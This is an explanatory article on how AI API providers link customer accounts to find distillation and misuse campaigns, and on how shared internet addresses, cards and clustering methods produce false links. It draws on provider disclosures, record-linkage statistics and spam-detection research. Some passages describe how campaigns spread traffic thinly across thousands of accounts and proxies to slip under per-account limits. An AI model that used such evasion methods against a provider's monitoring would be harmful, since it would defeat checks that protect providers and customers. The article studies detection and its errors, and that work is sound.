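# False links between AI API customers who share infrastructure

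## What does it mean to link AI API accounts, and why do providers do it?

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to their AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. These providers also look for signs that one hidden actor controls a group of accounts, such as a shared internet address or payment card. Unrelated customers also share such things, and a provider that mistakes them for one actor may punish one customer for what another did.

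Two unrelated start-ups might rent desks in the same office. One makes scheduling software for dentists and the other summarises contracts. Both use the office's internet connection, so their requests reach the provider from the same public IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. They signed up in the same month and built their products on the same published sample code. In the provider's records, they look much like one customer with two accounts. If the provider concludes that they are one customer and then bans the contract firm for breaking its terms, the dental firm may lose its access the same day.

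### Accounts, signals and links

An account is a customer record at a provider, with its own login, API keys and billing. An API key is a secret string that the customer's software sends with each request so the provider can identify and bill the customer. An organization is the unit a provider uses for billing and administration, and it may hold one person or thousands of users and keys.

A signal is an observed attribute that two accounts may share. A link is a provider's recorded judgement that two accounts belong to the same actor. A cluster is a set of accounts joined by links, which the provider treats as one actor. A false link joins accounts that belong to different, unconnected actors. The signal behind a false link can be accurate. The two start-ups really do send their traffic from one address, but the provider is wrong to infer from this that they have the same owner.

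Signals fall into five main types. Network signals are the addresses and networks that requests come from. Payment signals include the card, bank and billing address. Device and software signals describe the machine, browser or code library that makes the request. Content and timing signals cover what requests contain and when they arrive, such as identical instructions coming from many accounts in the same minute. Declared identity is what the customer has told the provider, such as a name, email address, company or phone number.

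### Why one account at a time is not enough

The simplest way to police an API is to review each account on its own for requests that break a rule or for unusual volume. This catches careless customers, but an actor who spreads the same work over thousands of accounts can keep each one from looking suspicious.

Distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the case that providers have described most fully. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. In a distillation campaign, someone collects the outputs of another company's model on a large scale, against that company's terms, for the same purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) approximates a prompt from such campaigns. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights backed by "complete and transparent reasoning". Many honest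 analytics firms might send something similar. But Anthropic says that variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability, a pattern that a reviewer reading only one account's traffic would not see.

A campaign can spread its requests thinly across many accounts. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, describes almost 300,000 requests that passed through 5,380 accounts in ten days, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Another campaign in the report averaged about 13. Some accounts surely carried far more than others, but a volume limit low enough to catch the average account would also catch a student asking for help with homework.

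Providers also link accounts because banning one does little if its owner can open another. The September report describes an actor who used Claude, Anthropic's model, to buy goods for Russian government and defence customers. Each request was mundane, such as a price quote or a supplier lookup. Anthropic banned the account and then began monitoring for attempts by the same actor to open new ones. This monitoring has to compare new accounts with the banned one, so it could wrongly link a new customer whose account happens to resemble it.

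### What the providers have disclosed

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the campaigns broke both its terms of service and its regional restrictions. It said it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence" by correlating IP addresses, examining infrastructure and request metadata (the technical details that accompany a request), and in some cases comparing findings with other companies that had seen the same actors.

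Anthropic's evidence differs by campaign. For DeepSeek's, which involved over 150,000 exchanges, Anthropic cites identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts, and says metadata led it to specific researchers at the lab. Moonshot's campaign, with over 3.4 million exchanges, used hundreds of accounts of various types, which made the coordination harder to see. Metadata from that campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax's campaign, the largest at over 13 million exchanges, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

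Metadata that leads to a named employee is much better evidence than a shared address, but only for the accounts that carried it. In its disclosure, Anthropic does not say how many of the 24,000 accounts it tied to a laboratory this way and how many it added because they resembled or shared something with the others. A provider can correctly identify the actor behind a campaign and still include unrelated accounts in the cluster it attributes to that actor.

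By September the list had grown to seven laboratories, all based in China. Five of them come with figures in the Anthropic report:

| Laboratory | Exchanges attributed | Period in 2026 | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | over 3,500 at the daily peak; nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day episode |
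| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | no figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day episode |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 |

For the other two, SenseTime and MiniMax, the report describes methods but gives no counts. Press coverage has confused the figures in the Alibaba row. Süddeutsche Zeitung, for example, reports that the 151 million exchanges came from over 3,500 accounts. In the report, the 3,500 figure refers to the campaign's peak, when it reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. It cannot be the total, because the first pool alone was larger. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the US think tank SCSP, summarises an earlier Anthropic disclosure that Alibaba-affiliated operators used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September report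 gives no total number of accounts for the campaign to compare with that figure.

According to the same report, the company tries to attribute activity on proxy services (intermediaries that pass on other people's requests) to a specific organization, meaning a company or laboratory. It can then act against everything attributed to that organization at once, instead of banning the proxy services' accounts one by one. This is a sensible response to an opponent with thousands of accounts, but it makes each link more consequential, because a single wrong one can subject an outsider to a penalty designed for a laboratory.

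OpenAI published a similar but less certain account, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, on 30 September 2026. It describes an effort that began in July to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the activity spiked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users, or about four requests each. OpenAI placed people associated with Moonshot at the core of the campaign, but it did not say how many of the users were connected to Moonshot, and it was not sure that all the operators were one actor. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* gives a wider figure of more than 15,000 users with related activity. OpenAI's case therefore involves a core group of unstated size within a much larger group that behaved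 alike, and similar behaviour is a weaker claim than common ownership.

Providers were linking accounts before the dispute over distillation. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024, including scams and covert influence operations. They do not count individual accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to draw out the reasoning of Google's Gemini models, and says that Google disables "the projects and accounts associated with bad actors". It does not name any laboratory in connection with the campaign or give a number of accounts.

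### How far outsiders can check

All of these attributions are the companies' own. Even SCSP, which takes the threat seriously and wants a firmer American response, calls the figures provider-reported allegations that nobody has independently verified. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the connection to Moonshot. The three laboratories named in February had not replied to a request for comment when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond in September. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

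CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* covers a joint advisory in which the NSA, CISA and the FBI, all US agencies, allege that Chinese companies route millions of requests across different accounts and platforms. This is some outside support for the claim that such campaigns exist, but it has no bearing on whether a particular account belonged to one.

Neither of Anthropic's two reports gives an error rate for its attributions. The company reports linking 24,000 accounts, but not how many of those it later found to belong to somebody else. Anthropic has since published *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), which says that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that a classifier, a program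 that sorts requests, blocks extraction attempts with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. That rate concerns mistakes in identifying attempts to extract reasoning, so it doesn't show how accurately Anthropic links accounts. The Tribune also doesn't say whether the 0.1% is a share of requests, conversations or customers.

### Three errors and a missed link

A ban on someone who did nothing wrong is usually called a false positive. The term covers at least three kinds of mistake, which have different remedies.

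A provider may link the accounts of unrelated customers, as in the case of the two start-ups. This is a false link, because the accounts are not controlled by one actor. Better evidence about ownership would correct it.

A provider may also link people who really are connected, and then hold all of them responsible for what one did. Two colleagues at a university may use the same card, network and email domain because they have the same employer. If one of them breaks the rules and both lose access, the penalty is too broad even though the link is accurate. The provider could avoid this by limiting the penalty to the user or key involved, but not by gathering more evidence of the connection. Anthropic's September report describes a case that may be similar. A China-based studio ran over 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as people, and Anthropic banned the accounts and organizations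 it attributed to the operation, including accounts that the studio's employees held directly. Those employees may all have worked on the deception, but Anthropic does not say in the report how it judged each one's role.

Both mistakes lead to collateral enforcement, in which a provider penalizes people for someone else's violation because it has grouped them with the violator. A provider can also correctly link accounts that broke no rule. Suppose a consultant keeps a separate account for each client to separate the bills, as the provider's terms allow, and runs the same test over thousands of documents. The accounts would show high volume and repetitive structure, two of the traits that Anthropic lists as hallmarks of a distillation attack. The provider could correctly identify the accounts as belonging to one person but mistake the consultant's work for an attack.

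Stolen keys don't fit neatly into any of these categories. According to Anthropic, proxy services often run on API credentials taken from legitimate companies and individuals. Linking such an account to the attacker correctly identifies who sent the traffic, but not who owns the account.

A missed link, the opposite of a false link, is a failure to connect accounts that belong to one actor. The September report shows how any account a provider overlooks can give a banned actor a way back in. After Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second pool. In another case, Anthropic banned all the accounts it had associated with a platform that supplied Claude to virologists in countries where Anthropic does not sell it. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

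The second pool also shows how difficult it is to decide which accounts belong in a cluster. Some of its accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many organizations use the same proxy networks. Anthropic had to act on the pool to stop the campaign, but linking every account in it to Alibaba would have treated three competitors as one actor.

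A provider that requires less evidence to link accounts will miss fewer campaigns but link more unrelated customers, unless it finds better signals. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) describes a broader version of this tradeoff, saying that AI companies must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. Providers can notice missed links more easily than false ones. A missed link tends to show up in the provider's own logs as traffic that continues after a ban. When a false link leads to a ban, the traffic stops just as it would if the ban were correct, so the provider may learn of the mistake only if the customer complains.

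## How much does one shared signal prove?

Statisticians face a version of this problem when they match records from two files on the same population, such as a census and a later survey, without an identity number. Two records may give the same surname because they describe one person, or because the surname is common. Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969) set out the standard model for weighing such agreements, and it applies equally well to accounts that share an address or a card. In its February disclosure, Anthropic named the kinds of signal behind its links but not the weight it gave each one. Outsiders therefore can't check its calculations, but they can work out how much a given signal could prove.

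### Coincidence and base rates

The model needs two probabilities for each signal. The first, m, is the chance that two accounts share the signal if one actor controls both. It is usually below 1, because an actor may use several addresses or cards. The second, u, is the chance that two accounts share the signal if they belong to strangers. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to open-source linkage software from the UK Ministry of Justice, describes u as a measure of coincidence. The ratio of m to u determines how strongly a shared signal suggests that one actor controls both accounts. If 60% of same-actor pairs and 60% of stranger pairs share a signal, the ratio is 1 and the signal is not evidence either way.

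The ratio m/u, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio or Bayes factor, updates an estimate made before anyone looked at the signal:

posterior odds = prior odds × m/u

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 3/(1 + 3), or 75%.

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and the odds that one actor controls any two picked at random are 1 in a million. Suppose also that m, the probability that two accounts under common control share an internet address, is 0.6, and that u, the same probability for two accounts under separate control, is 0.00001. If the two accounts share an address, the odds of common control rise by a factor of 60,000, but only to 0.06, which is a probability of about 6%.

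A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. One actor controls both accounts in about 500,000 of those pairs, and 300,000 of these share an address. Only one in 100,000 of the remaining pairs shares an address, but that is still about 5 million pairs. If the provider linked every pair with a shared address, about 94% of its links would be false.

A low error rate can hide this. Fellegi and Sunter's method sorts pairs into links, non-links and possible links, which someone has to check by hand. The user chooses what fraction of stranger pairs the method may wrongly link and what fraction of true pairs it may wrongly reject, and the method then leaves as few pairs as possible to check. Fellegi and Sunter point out that their result doesn't depend on how common true pairs are, because each error rate is measured only among stranger pairs or only among true pairs. The invented provider could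 therefore truthfully report that it wrongly links only one in 100,000 pairs of strangers, even though most of its links are false.

People usually work with the logarithm of m/u, called the match weight, because weights can be added while ratios must be multiplied. In base 2, each extra point doubles the odds. The prior in the example has a weight of −19.93 and the shared address adds 15.87, for a total of −4.06. A total of zero means even odds, and in Splink, a total of about 7 corresponds to a 99% probability. The shared address brings the provider most of the way to even odds, but the provider would need about 11 more points to be 99% sure.

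Signals that differ are also evidence. *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm* (Resnick, 2017) gives the weight of a disagreement as the logarithm of (1 − m)/(1 − u). If the two accounts had used different addresses, the difference would have multiplied the odds by about 0.4. An investigator who lists only what two accounts have in common leaves out this evidence. Still, a factor of 0.4 has little effect next to one of 60,000. An actor who spreads work over many accounts often uses different addresses anyway, so pointing to a difference does little to clear an innocent customer.

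### A home address and a campus address

The u of 0.00001 is an average over all addresses, so a provider that applied it to every address would make large mistakes. Fellegi and Sunter calculated u separately for each surname and found that agreement on a rarer name should count for more. Splink's *Term-Frequency Adjustments* gives the example of a prison population in which men outnumber women ten to one. Two records of different prisoners are far more likely to agree on "male" than on "female", so a single u for gender is too low for men and too high for women. Splink can correct for this by basing u on how often each value occurs.

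Suppose that two of the provider's million accounts use one home address, while 5,000 use the address of a university campus:

| Shared address | Accounts using it | u | m/u | Chance that one actor controls a given pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 2 | 0.000002 | 300,000 | about 23% |
| Campus | 5,000 | 0.005 | 120 | about 0.01% |

Using the average u would have given both pairs the same 6%, which is several hundred times too high for the campus pair. A hub, meaning a signal value that very many accounts share, therefore provides almost no evidence about any two of them, even if the provider recorded it perfectly.

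The figure for the home is less reliable than it looks, because it rests on a count of two. Splink lets users set a minimum u for very rare values, since a rare spelling of a name may be a typing error that several people made. Rare addresses need similar caution, because an address with two AI customers might belong to a family or to a large building where nobody else has signed up yet. The provider's records show how many of its accounts use an address, which can be far fewer than the number of people who use it.

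### When two signals have one cause

A careful investigator who sees a 6% chance will look for more evidence. Suppose the two accounts also have the same billing postcode. Half of same-actor pairs share a postcode (m = 0.5), and so do one in a thousand pairs of strangers (u = 0.001). The ratio m/u is 500, and multiplying the odds of 0.06 by 500 gives odds of 30, or a probability of about 97%.

This multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent both among accounts with the same owner and among accounts with different owners. But strangers who share an internet address are often more likely to share a postcode too. The dental and contract start-ups from the earlier example rent desks in one building, so they use the same connection and may well give the same postcode. Suppose 40% of strangers who share an internet address also share a postcode, while the others send their bills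 to a home or an accountant. The postcode's u, given the shared internet address, is then 0.4 instead of 0.001. The ratio falls to 1.25, and the probability rises only from about 6% to 7%.

The same example in numbers of pairs:

| Pairs of accounts | Controlled by one actor | Belonging to strangers | Chance of one actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 500,000 | about 500 billion | 0.0001% |
| Same internet address | 300,000 | 5 million | 6% |
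| Same address and postcode, if independent | 150,000 | 5,000 | 97% |
| Same address and postcode, if offices explain both | 150,000 | 2 million | 7% |

In both of the last two rows, the investigator sees two matching signals. Counting matches overstates the evidence when one innocent cause produces them all. Two firms in one building may also keep the same working hours and use the same time zone, so a list of five matches could show only that the accounts are in the same place. The investigator needs evidence that a shared office doesn't explain, perhaps like the metadata that Anthropic says led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

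Fellegi and Sunter knew that their calculations assumed independence. They warned that without it the weights could not be interpreted as probabilities, but they believed the links would still be largely accurate as long as the files contained enough identifying information.

Later measurements were less reassuring. In *Proposed Improvement in Computer Matching Techniques*, Belin checked the method on a 1986 test census in Los Angeles, where the US Census Bureau had matched people in the census to people in a follow-up survey. The program's operator could specify a tolerable rate of false matches, but the observed rate was higher than the specified rate at every setting Belin tested. When the specified rate was 0.001%, 2.24% of the declared matches were false. When it was 5%, 6.27% were false.

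Belin blames the assumption of independence, which earlier work had shown to be wrong for these data. Some of the gap may also arise because his observed rate is a share of declared matches, while Fellegi and Sunter's error level is a share of pairs that don't match. The table above shows how far apart those two shares can be. Either way, the number the operator entered was a poor guide to how many matches were wrong.

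A recent test on very different data went worse. *CVPL* (2026) examines how easily someone could re-identify records in privacy-protected tables. These tables often preserve the correlations between columns so that they stay useful to researchers, which breaks the independence assumption. The Fellegi-Sunter method linked 93% of the records, but only 13% of its links were correct. Those figures don't carry over to API accounts, but the method erred in the direction you would expect from the office example.

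Dependence between signals seems to matter less when the signals are strong. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review of the field, describes a comparison in which modelling dependence improved accuracy when the fields were poor at telling people apart, but made little difference when they were good at it. This partly vindicates Fellegi and Sunter. Whether postcode and address are independent hardly matters if two accounts also match on a verified passport, but it almost entirely determines how much the match proves if the provider has nothing else.

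### Starting from a known bad account

Investigators usually start from an account that broke the rules and ask what else its owner controls, rather than comparing accounts at random. This changes the prior probability that two accounts have the same owner, sometimes by a lot.

Suppose the provider has banned an account whose owner also controls 100 other accounts. The prior odds that any other account belongs to that owner are now about 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million. About 60 of the owner's other accounts share an address with the banned one, and so do about 10 accounts that belong to strangers. An account that shares the address therefore has about an 86% chance of belonging to the same owner, compared with 6% for a random pair that shares an address. A shared address can therefore be reasonable grounds for suspicion during a large campaign.

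But the prior depends on the size of the campaign, which the provider may not know. If the banned actor has only one other account, a link based on a shared address is again correct only about 6% of the time. If the provider estimates the size by counting the accounts it has already linked, each false link makes the campaign look bigger and the next link easier to accept. This problem gets worse once the provider builds clusters from many pairs.

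Even with a high prior, sharing a hub address is weak evidence of a common owner. If the banned account used the campus address, its owner's 60 accounts would be among 5,000 there, so only about 1% of the accounts linked by that address would be the owner's.

Investigators can also raise the prior by narrowing the search. When Anthropic watched for the return of the actor who had been buying goods for Russian customers, it was looking for new accounts, which excluded most of its existing customers. Record linkage programs do something similar, called "blocking", when they compare only records that already agree on something. Where blocking has greatly reduced the number of unmatched pairs, Fellegi and Sunter advise using the proportion of true matches within the smaller set.

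The provider must then avoid counting the same evidence twice. If it looks only at the 70 accounts that share the banned account's address, it can use 86% as the prior for that group, but that figure already takes the shared address into account. Multiplying the odds by 60,000 again would raise the probability to near certainty without any new evidence.

### Where the numbers come from

These calculations all assume that the provider knows m and u. Resnick notes that it could get both by counting if it had a set of pairs whose ownership it knew for certain. m is the share of same-actor pairs that have the signal in common, and u is the share of stranger pairs that do.

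The provider can estimate u fairly well even without such a set. Two accounts picked at random almost always belong to strangers, so it can take a random sample of pairs and count how many share the signal. It can test whether two signals are dependent in much the same way. In the example, 5.3 million pairs share an address. If address and postcode were independent among strangers, about 3% of those pairs would also share a postcode. If offices explained both, about 41% would. The provider could tell these two cases apart from its own records without knowing who owns any account. An average over all addresses would hide differences between an office block and a home, so the provider would have to repeat the count for different kinds of address.

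Estimating m is harder because same-actor pairs are rare and their owners may be hiding. Expectation-maximization (EM) can estimate m without labels. It starts with guesses for m, u and the share of pairs with one owner, and uses them to calculate how likely each pair is to be a match. It then recalculates m and u, weighting each pair by that likelihood, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

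EM finds two groups that fit the data, but they may be the wrong two groups. In *Improved Decision Rules in the Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage*, Winkler (1993) used US Census Bureau files that contained names and addresses. The method was supposed to separate pairs of records for one person from pairs for different people, but it separated pairs that shared an address from pairs that didn't. This put different members of one household in the same group as true matches. It worked better with three groups: matches, different people at the same address, and different people at different addresses. An API provider would probably need an extra group for strangers in one office. Even with three groups, Winkler found that people had to set the thresholds by hand, and the method still couldn't estimate its error rates accurately.

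The other obvious source of labels is the provider's history of bans. The provider could treat accounts it once banned together as having one owner, and accounts it left alone as unrelated. But these labels record what the provider decided, which may differ from who owned the accounts. Fellegi and Sunter describe a proposal to estimate m and u from a labelled sample, which requires someone to identify the matches in that sample "with negligible error". They doubted that this would be easy even with ordinary records.

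Past false links can badly distort these estimates. Suppose 1,000 pairs of strangers share an office address, and 400 of those pairs also share a postcode. The true u for the postcode, given the address, is 0.4. Suppose also that an earlier rule linked 390 of those 400 pairs, and the provider banned the accounts and never reversed the bans. The labels now count those 390 pairs as same-actor pairs. Of the 610 pairs still labelled as strangers, only 10 share a postcode, so the provider would estimate u at about 0.016. Even if its estimate of m stayed at 0.5, the postcode would appear to multiply the odds by about 30, when the true factor is 1.25. The mislabelled pairs are the ones that would have shown that the rule was wrong, and the new model would report even higher confidence than the old one.

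Successful appeals would correct only some of these labels. Missed links cause the opposite error, because the provider counts accounts with the same owner as belonging to strangers, which raises u. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

Belin's proposed remedy was to use past matches that clerks had reviewed, so that the labels didn't simply repeat the program's own decisions. Estimates based on Los Angeles predicted the false-match rate in a 1988 test census in St. Louis quite well, but estimates based on St. Louis put the Los Angeles rate several times too high. Good labels from one population can therefore still mislead in another, although in this case the error was on the cautious side.

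Even the overall error rate is difficult to measure. *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates* (2007), a Census Bureau paper, argues that estimating it is probably impossible in general without labelled data and "exceptionally difficult" with it. Anthropic gave no error rate for its attributions, possibly because it doesn't have a reliable one.

Any estimate also goes out of date. In their formula for surnames, Fellegi and Sunter lower m to allow for people who change their name between one file and the next. Internet addresses can change users much faster than people change surnames. Suppose a banned account used an address in January and a new account appears there in July. The banned actor may have moved on, and the internet provider may have given the address to another customer. If m had fallen from 0.6 to 0.06 by then and u had stayed the same, the 6% for a random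 pair would become 0.6%. An API provider can't make this correction if it records that two accounts used the same address but not when.

The weights also need updating. Fellegi and Sunter allow weights from one linkage to be reused in another only if the populations are the same and the process that produces the records hasn't changed. Operators of a distillation campaign have good reason to change how they connect after a ban, so an m measured on last year's campaigns may not describe this year's.

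## How do a few false links join thousands of strangers into one cluster?

Once a provider has decided which pairs of accounts to link, the simplest way to build clusters is to group all accounts connected by a chain of links. Suppose the founder of the contract start-up also pays for her brother's account with her card. Her brother, a student, uses the same laboratory connection as a classmate. A provider that links accounts by address and card will link the dental start-up to the contract start-up, the contract start-up to the brother, and the brother to the classmate. If it groups accounts this way, it will treat the dental start-up and the classmate as one actor, although they share neither an address nor a card.

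Accounts and the links between them form a graph, in which each account is a node and each link is an edge. A connected component is a set of nodes in which you can get from any node to any other by following edges. The evidence that two accounts in a component have the same owner gets weaker as the chain of links between them gets longer. If A and B have the same owner, and B and C do too, then so do A and C, but the provider can't be certain of either link. If each of three links has a 90% chance of being correct, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are correct is about 73%. For ten links, it is about 35%. A provider that treats each component as one actor ignores this, and groups accounts ten links apart with the same confidence as direct neighbours.

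### How a giant cluster appears

Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, all with different owners, and its rule falsely links any pair with a probability of 2 in 100,000. Each account could be linked to 99,999 others, so it has about two false links on average. If you start at one account and follow its links, you typically reach two accounts, then four, then eight. The growth slows only when most links lead back to accounts you have already reached, and by then the cluster contains about 80% of all accounts. If the average were 0.5 false links per account, each step would reach about half as many new accounts as the last, so you would soon run out of links to follow. The largest cluster would usually have a few dozen accounts.

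Large clusters of strangers become likely once accounts average more than one false link each. *BotGraph* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2009), a study of spammers' accounts at Microsoft's Hotmail, uses a theorem about graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge. Below an average of one edge per node, the largest component is very likely tiny, and its size grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. Above one, a "giant component" very likely appears, and its size grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

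The size of the giant cluster follows from a short calculation. Let c be the average number of false links per account and S the share of accounts in the giant cluster. An account stays out of the cluster only if none of its links leads into it. If links fall at random, the probability of this is about e^(−cS), so

1 − S = e^(−cS)

For c = 2, the solution is S ≈ 0.80. Other values show how sudden the change is:

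| False links per account | False links in total | Largest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25,000 | a few dozen accounts |
| 1.1 | 55,000 | about 18% of accounts |
| 1.5 | 75,000 | about 58% |
| 2 | 100,000 | about 80% |
| 3 | 150,000 | about 94% |

Even in the last row, the provider wrongly links only 3 in every 100,000 pairs of strangers. A provider can also cross the threshold by growing, without changing its rule. If the rule wrongly links 2 in every 100,000 pairs, a provider with 25,000 accounts has an average of 0.5 false links per account and sees small clusters. If it grows to 100,000 accounts, the same rule puts most of its customers into one cluster.

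### Shared addresses and the people who move between them

In practice, false links aren't randomly distributed. When 500 accounts use one office address, a rule that links every pair with a shared address creates 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 links. That is more than the 100,000 false links that produced the 80% cluster, but these links all join the same 500 accounts, so the cluster would stop at 500 if the provider had no other false links.

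Now suppose all 100,000 customers work in 200 such offices, with 500 in each. The provider makes almost 25 million false links, or 499 per account, but no cluster is larger than 500. Then suppose 200 customers, one in every 500, also work at a second office chosen at random. Each of them links two offices, so the average office is connected to two others. The formula for accounts now applies to offices, and about 80% of them, with about 80,000 customers, merge into one cluster.

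The 200 people add only about 0.4% to the number of false links. A provider that monitored only that total would barely notice the change, even though its largest cluster had grown from 500 accounts to about 80,000. The damage depends less on the number of false links than on whether they connect previously separate groups.

### Keeping strangers apart

The most direct remedy is to discount hubs, the signal values that many accounts share. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a detection system at Facebook and Instagram. It reports that most login addresses had fewer than 100 users a day, while a few had more than 100,000. One address with 100,000 users produces about 5 billion pairs of users. A provider can ignore values shared by more than a set number of accounts, or give them a lower match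 weight as the number rises. Either method would remove the links in all 200 offices.

Discounting hubs doesn't stop chains of rare coincidences from linking strangers. The founder's card has two users, and the laboratory connection might have only two AI customers, so neither looks like a hub. The method also discards some correct links, because attackers share some addresses with innocent people. Cao and colleagues looked up a sample of the addresses behind the attacks they had detected and found that some belonged to proxies or public internet access points.

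Another remedy is to require more than one signal for each link. In the example with 100,000 accounts, suppose two independent signals each match 2 in 100,000 pairs of strangers. A rule that accepts either signal alone would create at least 100,000 false links, but a rule that requires both would create about two. The gain is much smaller if the signals have a common cause. If 40% of the strangers who match on the first signal also match on the second, as with the earlier office address and postcode, the average falls from two false links per account to 0.8. That is below the threshold, but the average would exceed it again if the customer base grew by a little over a quarter.

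Zhao and colleagues applied this idea to networks. Their system, BotGraph, linked two Hotmail accounts only if they shared addresses on at least two networks with different operators. It counted all the addresses they shared within one network as one, because internet providers often move addresses between customers. This removed most of the links, since pairs that shared only one network outnumbered pairs that shared two by almost a thousand to one. But phone users who roamed received addresses from several networks, so innocent people could still form a connected component. The rule also missed an actor whose accounts shared only one network.

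SynchroTrap adds time as a second condition. Two actions match if they happen within a set period, such as an hour, and involve the same address or the same target, such as a Facebook page. The system links two accounts if matched actions make up a large enough fraction of all their distinct actions over a longer period, such as a week. Two people who happen to log in from the same café at the same time would usually have too few other matches to be linked, but colleagues who work the same hours might have enough.

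Even with strict links, Cao and colleagues had to deal with chains. They used single-linkage clustering, which repeatedly merges the two groups containing the most similar pair of accounts. They point out that, with a fixed minimum similarity, this gives exactly the connected components. The first and last accounts in a SynchroTrap cluster may therefore have nothing in common. When Facebook cancelled the actions of detected accounts, it partly compensated for this by focusing on actions that matched at least one action by every other account in the cluster.

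A provider can also break up clusters after it has built them. BotGraph first formed components from pairs of accounts with at least two networks in common. If a component had more than 100 accounts, BotGraph required three shared networks within it, then four, and so on until the remaining pieces were small. Zhao and colleagues chose this design partly because no single threshold worked for every pattern of spamming, and partly because several spammers' accounts could form one component. The process soon separates groups joined by a few weak links. Its weakness is that it assumes weaker links are more likely to be wrong. Two colleagues may share several networks, while one actor's two pools of accounts may share almost none.

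Another way to split a cluster is to look for a bridge, which in graph theory is a link whose removal cuts a component in two. Every link between the dental start-up and the classmate is a bridge. The accounts of people who work at two offices also connect groups, and setting all 200 of them aside would separate the offices again. But if a second false link joins the same two groups, neither link is a bridge. Some bridges are also correct. A verified passport may be the only connection between two groups of accounts and still be the best evidence in the cluster, so the provider has to judge the evidence behind a link as well as its position.

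Community detection looks for groups with many links inside them and few links between them. *EvilCohort* (Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues, 2015) used it to find accounts that spammers controlled from networks of infected computers. It weighted the link between each pair of accounts by the number of internet addresses they shared, then applied the Louvain method. This method starts with each account in its own community and moves an account into a neighbour's community if that increases modularity, a measure of how much more of the link weight falls inside communities than chance would produce. When no move helps, the method treats each community as a single node and repeats the process. A few stray links between two dense groups usually won't merge them.

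In one day of data from a webmail service, Stringhini and colleagues estimated that an account used from ten or more addresses had a 32% chance of being innocent when they looked at accounts singly. The estimate fell to 1.7% when they also required the account to belong to a community. But community detection can't explain why a group is dense. If all 500 accounts in an office share an address, every pair of accounts is linked, and a community detection algorithm would easily find the group.

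### When a large cluster is evidence

Some of these researchers treated a large cluster as more suspicious than a small one. Facebook's security team discarded SynchroTrap clusters below 200 accounts because it had found that almost all users in larger ones were malicious. In *EvilCohort*, Stringhini and colleagues suggested a minimum size as an easy way to reduce errors, since the communities they judged to be mistakes averaged nine accounts, while the malicious ones averaged about 370. Zhao and colleagues used the giant component itself as a sign of spammers. In Hotmail's logs, ordinary users rarely formed a component of more than 100 accounts, while known spammers' accounts formed very large ones.

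False links alone can produce a cluster of 80,000, as calculated above, but only if enough of them remain. If a rule is strict enough to leave far fewer than one false link per account, coincidence produces only small clusters, and a large one needs another explanation, such as an attack. If the rule is looser, or many customers share both an office and a second network, a large cluster may consist mostly of strangers. A provider can't learn much from a cluster's size until it has estimated how large its clusters of innocent customers can become.

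A minimum size therefore protects families and small firms but not a university. A maximum size, above which the provider must split or review a cluster, would protect the university but might break up a real campaign. Anthropic attributed 5,380 accounts to Moonshot in one ten-day episode, and a limit of 1,000 accounts would have split them into at least six clusters.

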